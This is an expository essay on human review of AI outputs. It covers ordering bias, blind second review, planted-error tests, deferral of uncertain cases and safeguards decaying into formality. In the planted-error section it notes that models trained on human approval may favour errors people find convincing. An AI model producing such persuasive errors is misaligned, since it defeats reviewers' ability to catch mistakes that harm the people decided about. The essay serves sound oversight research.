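The order of a model's list of candidates can alone influence the reviewer. Police fingerprint systems compare a crime-scene print with a database and list the closest candidates, best match first. An examiner then decides whether any of them matches. Itiel Dror and colleagues (2012) gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists of 15 candidates each as part of their normal casework, and varied where the matching print appeared. Its position affected how often examiners missed it or called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners also made more false identifications near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down.

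Dror's experiment shows that the order of a list biases fingerprint examiners, which suggests shuffling the list and hiding the scores. The experiment did not measure how much shuffling would improve their decisions. Shuffling also removes useful information. If the true match is usually first, an examiner with a ranked list will usually find it at once, while one with a shuffled list of 15 has to look at eight prints on average. The extra work is manageable for 15 prints but not for 1,000 job applications.

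In a blind second review, a second person judges the case without seeing the model's output or the first reviewer's decision. Some of the best evidence comes from fingerprint work, although there people check other people's decisions, not a model's. Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2011) had 169 examiners compare prints whose true source was known to the researchers. The examiners wrongly declared a match six times, and no two of them made the same false identification, so a blind second examiner would probably have caught each one. They missed true matches much more often, and a second examiner would have caught most of those errors too. Ulery's team inferred this from the examiners' separate answers and did not run a trial of blind second review.

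It works less well when both parties find the same cases difficult. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a formula from research on software faults. Let b be the probability that the model gets a case wrong, and t the probability that the reviewer would miss the error. Averaged over all cases:

share of cases with an undetected error = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

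The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to make mistakes on the same cases as the model. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of files, and a blind reviewer's chance of missing an error averages 20% across all files. If the two rates were unrelated, 2% of files would have an error that the reviewer missed. Now suppose that a fifth of the files are hard. On these, the model is wrong 25% of the time and the reviewer misses 60% of errors. On the rest, the model is wrong 6.25% of the time and the reviewer misses 10% of errors. The averages are unchanged, but the reviewer now misses an error on 3.5% of files.

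Blinding reviewers cannot make a difficult file easier to judge. Replacing the second reviewer with another language model may not help either, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

Blind review requires a second full assessment of each file, plus a third opinion whenever the two assessments disagree. An office could instead apply it to 50 files in every 1,000. This would catch few errors in total, but the office could use the results to estimate how many remain in the other 950.

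### Planted errors and rare targets

Airport security has used seeded errors the longest. In a system called threat image projection, software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener reports the item or lets the bag through, the software reveals that the item was fake. Managers learn what share of these images each screener catches, and screeners get feedback that they almost never get from real bags.

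The images may also counteract people's tendency to answer "nothing here" more quickly when they rarely find anything. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary workload of a screening centre over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but 12% when they read the same images as a separate set, where half the cases had cancer. A reviewer whose model is right 99% of the time also sees few errors, so she may miss a larger share of them as the model improves, even if the remaining ones are no harder to see.

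Wolfe and his colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback reduced misses when people returned to searching for rare ones. Rarity mainly changed how readily people reported a target, not how well they could recognise one, so a remedy of this kind will tend to raise false alarms along with the catch rate. That is worthwhile in baggage screening, where opening an innocent bag takes a few minutes. If a false override means that a family loses a benefit, the office would have to count both the extra errors caught and the extra false overrides.

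Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs and the office adds 40 files with planted errors. The reviewer's work grows by only about 4%, but the share of wrong outputs she sees rises from 1% to almost 5%. If she catches half of the planted errors, the office can estimate her catch rate to within about 15 percentage points. The office also needs a reliable way to remove the planted files afterwards, so that no invented debt reaches a real person.

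This estimate applies to the model's own errors only if the planted ones resemble them. Ghanem proposes to measure the resemblance:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the model's own errors / miss rate on independently planted errors

Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of planted errors, and a later audit finds that she missed 50% of the model's own errors. The ratio of the second miss rate to the first is 2.5, and the office reported a catch rate of 80% when the true rate was 50%. A ratio of one would mean that the planted errors were a fair test. The ratio may well be high for language models trained on human approval, because that training favours errors that people find convincing. An office can reduce the problem by planting errors the model made in the past, with the names and details changed.

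Most of this evidence concerns measurement. After its testers did poorly on planted commands, for example, Anthropic relied on an automated check instead of training people to notice more. At airports, real weapons are so rare that it is hard to tell whether years of planted images have made screeners better at finding them. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that both novice and expert baggage screeners are often less accurate with an AI's help than the AI is alone.

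### Changes with thinner evidence

Other proposals rest mainly on comparisons between workplaces, interviews and expert opinion.

Requiring reviewers to justify approvals as well as rejections responds directly to the rules at Polish job centres and the UK Home Office, where only disagreement required an explanation. The closest experimental evidence is a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who ran the cockpit studies. They reported that students who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. This supports making people answer for their decisions in general, but the study did not test whether requiring explanations for both approvals and rejections raises the catch rate. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest a field where reviewers justify the decision in their own words. If each justification takes five minutes, justifying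 all 1,000 decisions would take 83 hours. Requiring justifications for a random 5% of approvals and 5% of rejections would take about four hours, and disagreeing would no longer mean extra work for reviewers.

The rationale for caseload limits is obvious, but there is little evidence for them. Anthropic's testers did worse after dozens of prompts, but this could be because they were tired or because they had by then seen a long run of safe commands. A proper test would randomly assign different daily quotas to similar reviewers and plant the same errors in each quota. More time alone may not be enough. In design workshops run by Faas and colleagues, experts preferred looking for the AI's typical weaknesses, or making sure that borderline answers were graded fairly, to checking every answer. The workshops had only four groups of three people, and their preferences don't show which approach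 catches more mistakes.

Reviewers who disagree with the model may also need protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the model should not harm a reviewer's career, which is a particular danger where managers judge staff by how many cases they finish. It also recommends training reviewers on cases in which the model is known to be wrong. These are design principles, not trial results. Kentucky's bail records do show that judges change their decisions when somebody else shares the blame, so protection could plausibly have a large effect. But protecting only overrides would push nervous reviewers towards overriding, just as the present rules often push them towards approval.

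Giving reviewers evidence the model lacked has better support, but that support is indirect. Reviewers who had such evidence, like Allegheny County's call workers, differed in many other ways from those who did not, like Sele and Chugunova's monitors. An office could test this directly by giving a random half of its reviewers the full file or a phone call with the applicant, then comparing the two halves' catch rates and false override rates.

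Practice without the model is meant to preserve the skill that reviewers need. There is some evidence that doctors lose skill when they rely on a model, from Polish hospitals that introduced an AI tool to find growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without the tool before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same period, so the comparison does not prove that the tool eroded anyone's skill. It also does not show that regular sessions without the tool would have prevented the fall. If the tool does help doctors find more growths, they would miss more during those sessions. Having doctors record a judgment before they see the tool's output would give them some practice on every case without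 denying patients the tool.

Sending only uncertain cases to people changes the reviewer's job more than any other proposal. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) distinguishes this from the usual arrangement, in which people make every decision with AI assistance. With deferral, a "deferral model" refers a fraction of cases to people and decides the rest.

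An experiment with fact-checkers gives some support for leaving cases to an AI when it is very confident. The fact-checkers saw the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. According to a researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, when the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done on its own, and they sometimes overrode it even when its estimate was 95%.

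An example shows how large the gain can be. A model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases. Its confidence is high on 800 cases, of which it gets 16 wrong, and low on the other 200, of which it gets 84 wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of errors and makes 10% of correct outputs wrong.

| Cases reviewed | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| All 1,000 | 60 | 90 | 87% |
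| The 200 uncertain cases | 50 | 12 | about 94% |

Whether the same reviewer makes results better or worse depends on the arrangement. Routing should also reduce the rare-target effect, because errors are common among the cases she sees. If her hours stay the same, she also has five times as long for each case.

The example assumes that her two rates stay the same, although uncertain cases may be harder for her too. It also assumes that the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Nobody would review the 16 confident errors, and these could be the worst ones if the model is overconfident about an unfamiliar kind of case. Reviewing a random sample of confident cases would reveal this overconfidence, though slowly. Routing may also be unlawful where the law requires a person to consider every decision.

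### When a safeguard becomes a formality

Reviewers can keep completing the steps of any of these procedures after they have stopped thinking about them. In the veterinary trial, the form started with every finding marked as absent. Only about 7% of findings were present, so a radiologist who submitted it unchanged would have recorded a "first judgment" that was about 93% correct without looking at the image. The radiologists in the trial did not do this, since they identified most of the findings that were present. But a busy clinic that checked only the accuracy of first judgments would not notice if its staff began to. It would have to check how many of the findings that were present those judgments included, and how long staff looked at the image before they revealed the flags.

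A compulsory delay is even easier to evade, because a reviewer can spend the 30 seconds answering email. Written justifications turn into stock phrases, and a reviewer can now have a language model write a new one for each case. An auditor could remove the model's prediction from a sample of files and ask a colleague to work out the decision from the justification and the evidence. If a justification would fit any file equally well, the reviewer probably didn't write it about that particular case.

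Blind review fails when the second reviewer can guess the first decision. If an office sends only refusals for a second opinion, the reviewer knows that every file she receives was refused. Mixing in some approvals means she can no longer be sure, but it also creates more work.

Planting errors doesn't help staff catch real ones if they can recognise the planted ones. An airport screener may notice that a planted image of a gun has unusually sharp edges, and a benefits officer may learn that the test files all arrive on Monday. They will then catch more planted errors but miss as many real ones as before. If officers catch 95% of planted errors, but a blind re-examination of ordinary approved files shows that they catch only 30% of real ones, the office has trained them to recognise the tests.
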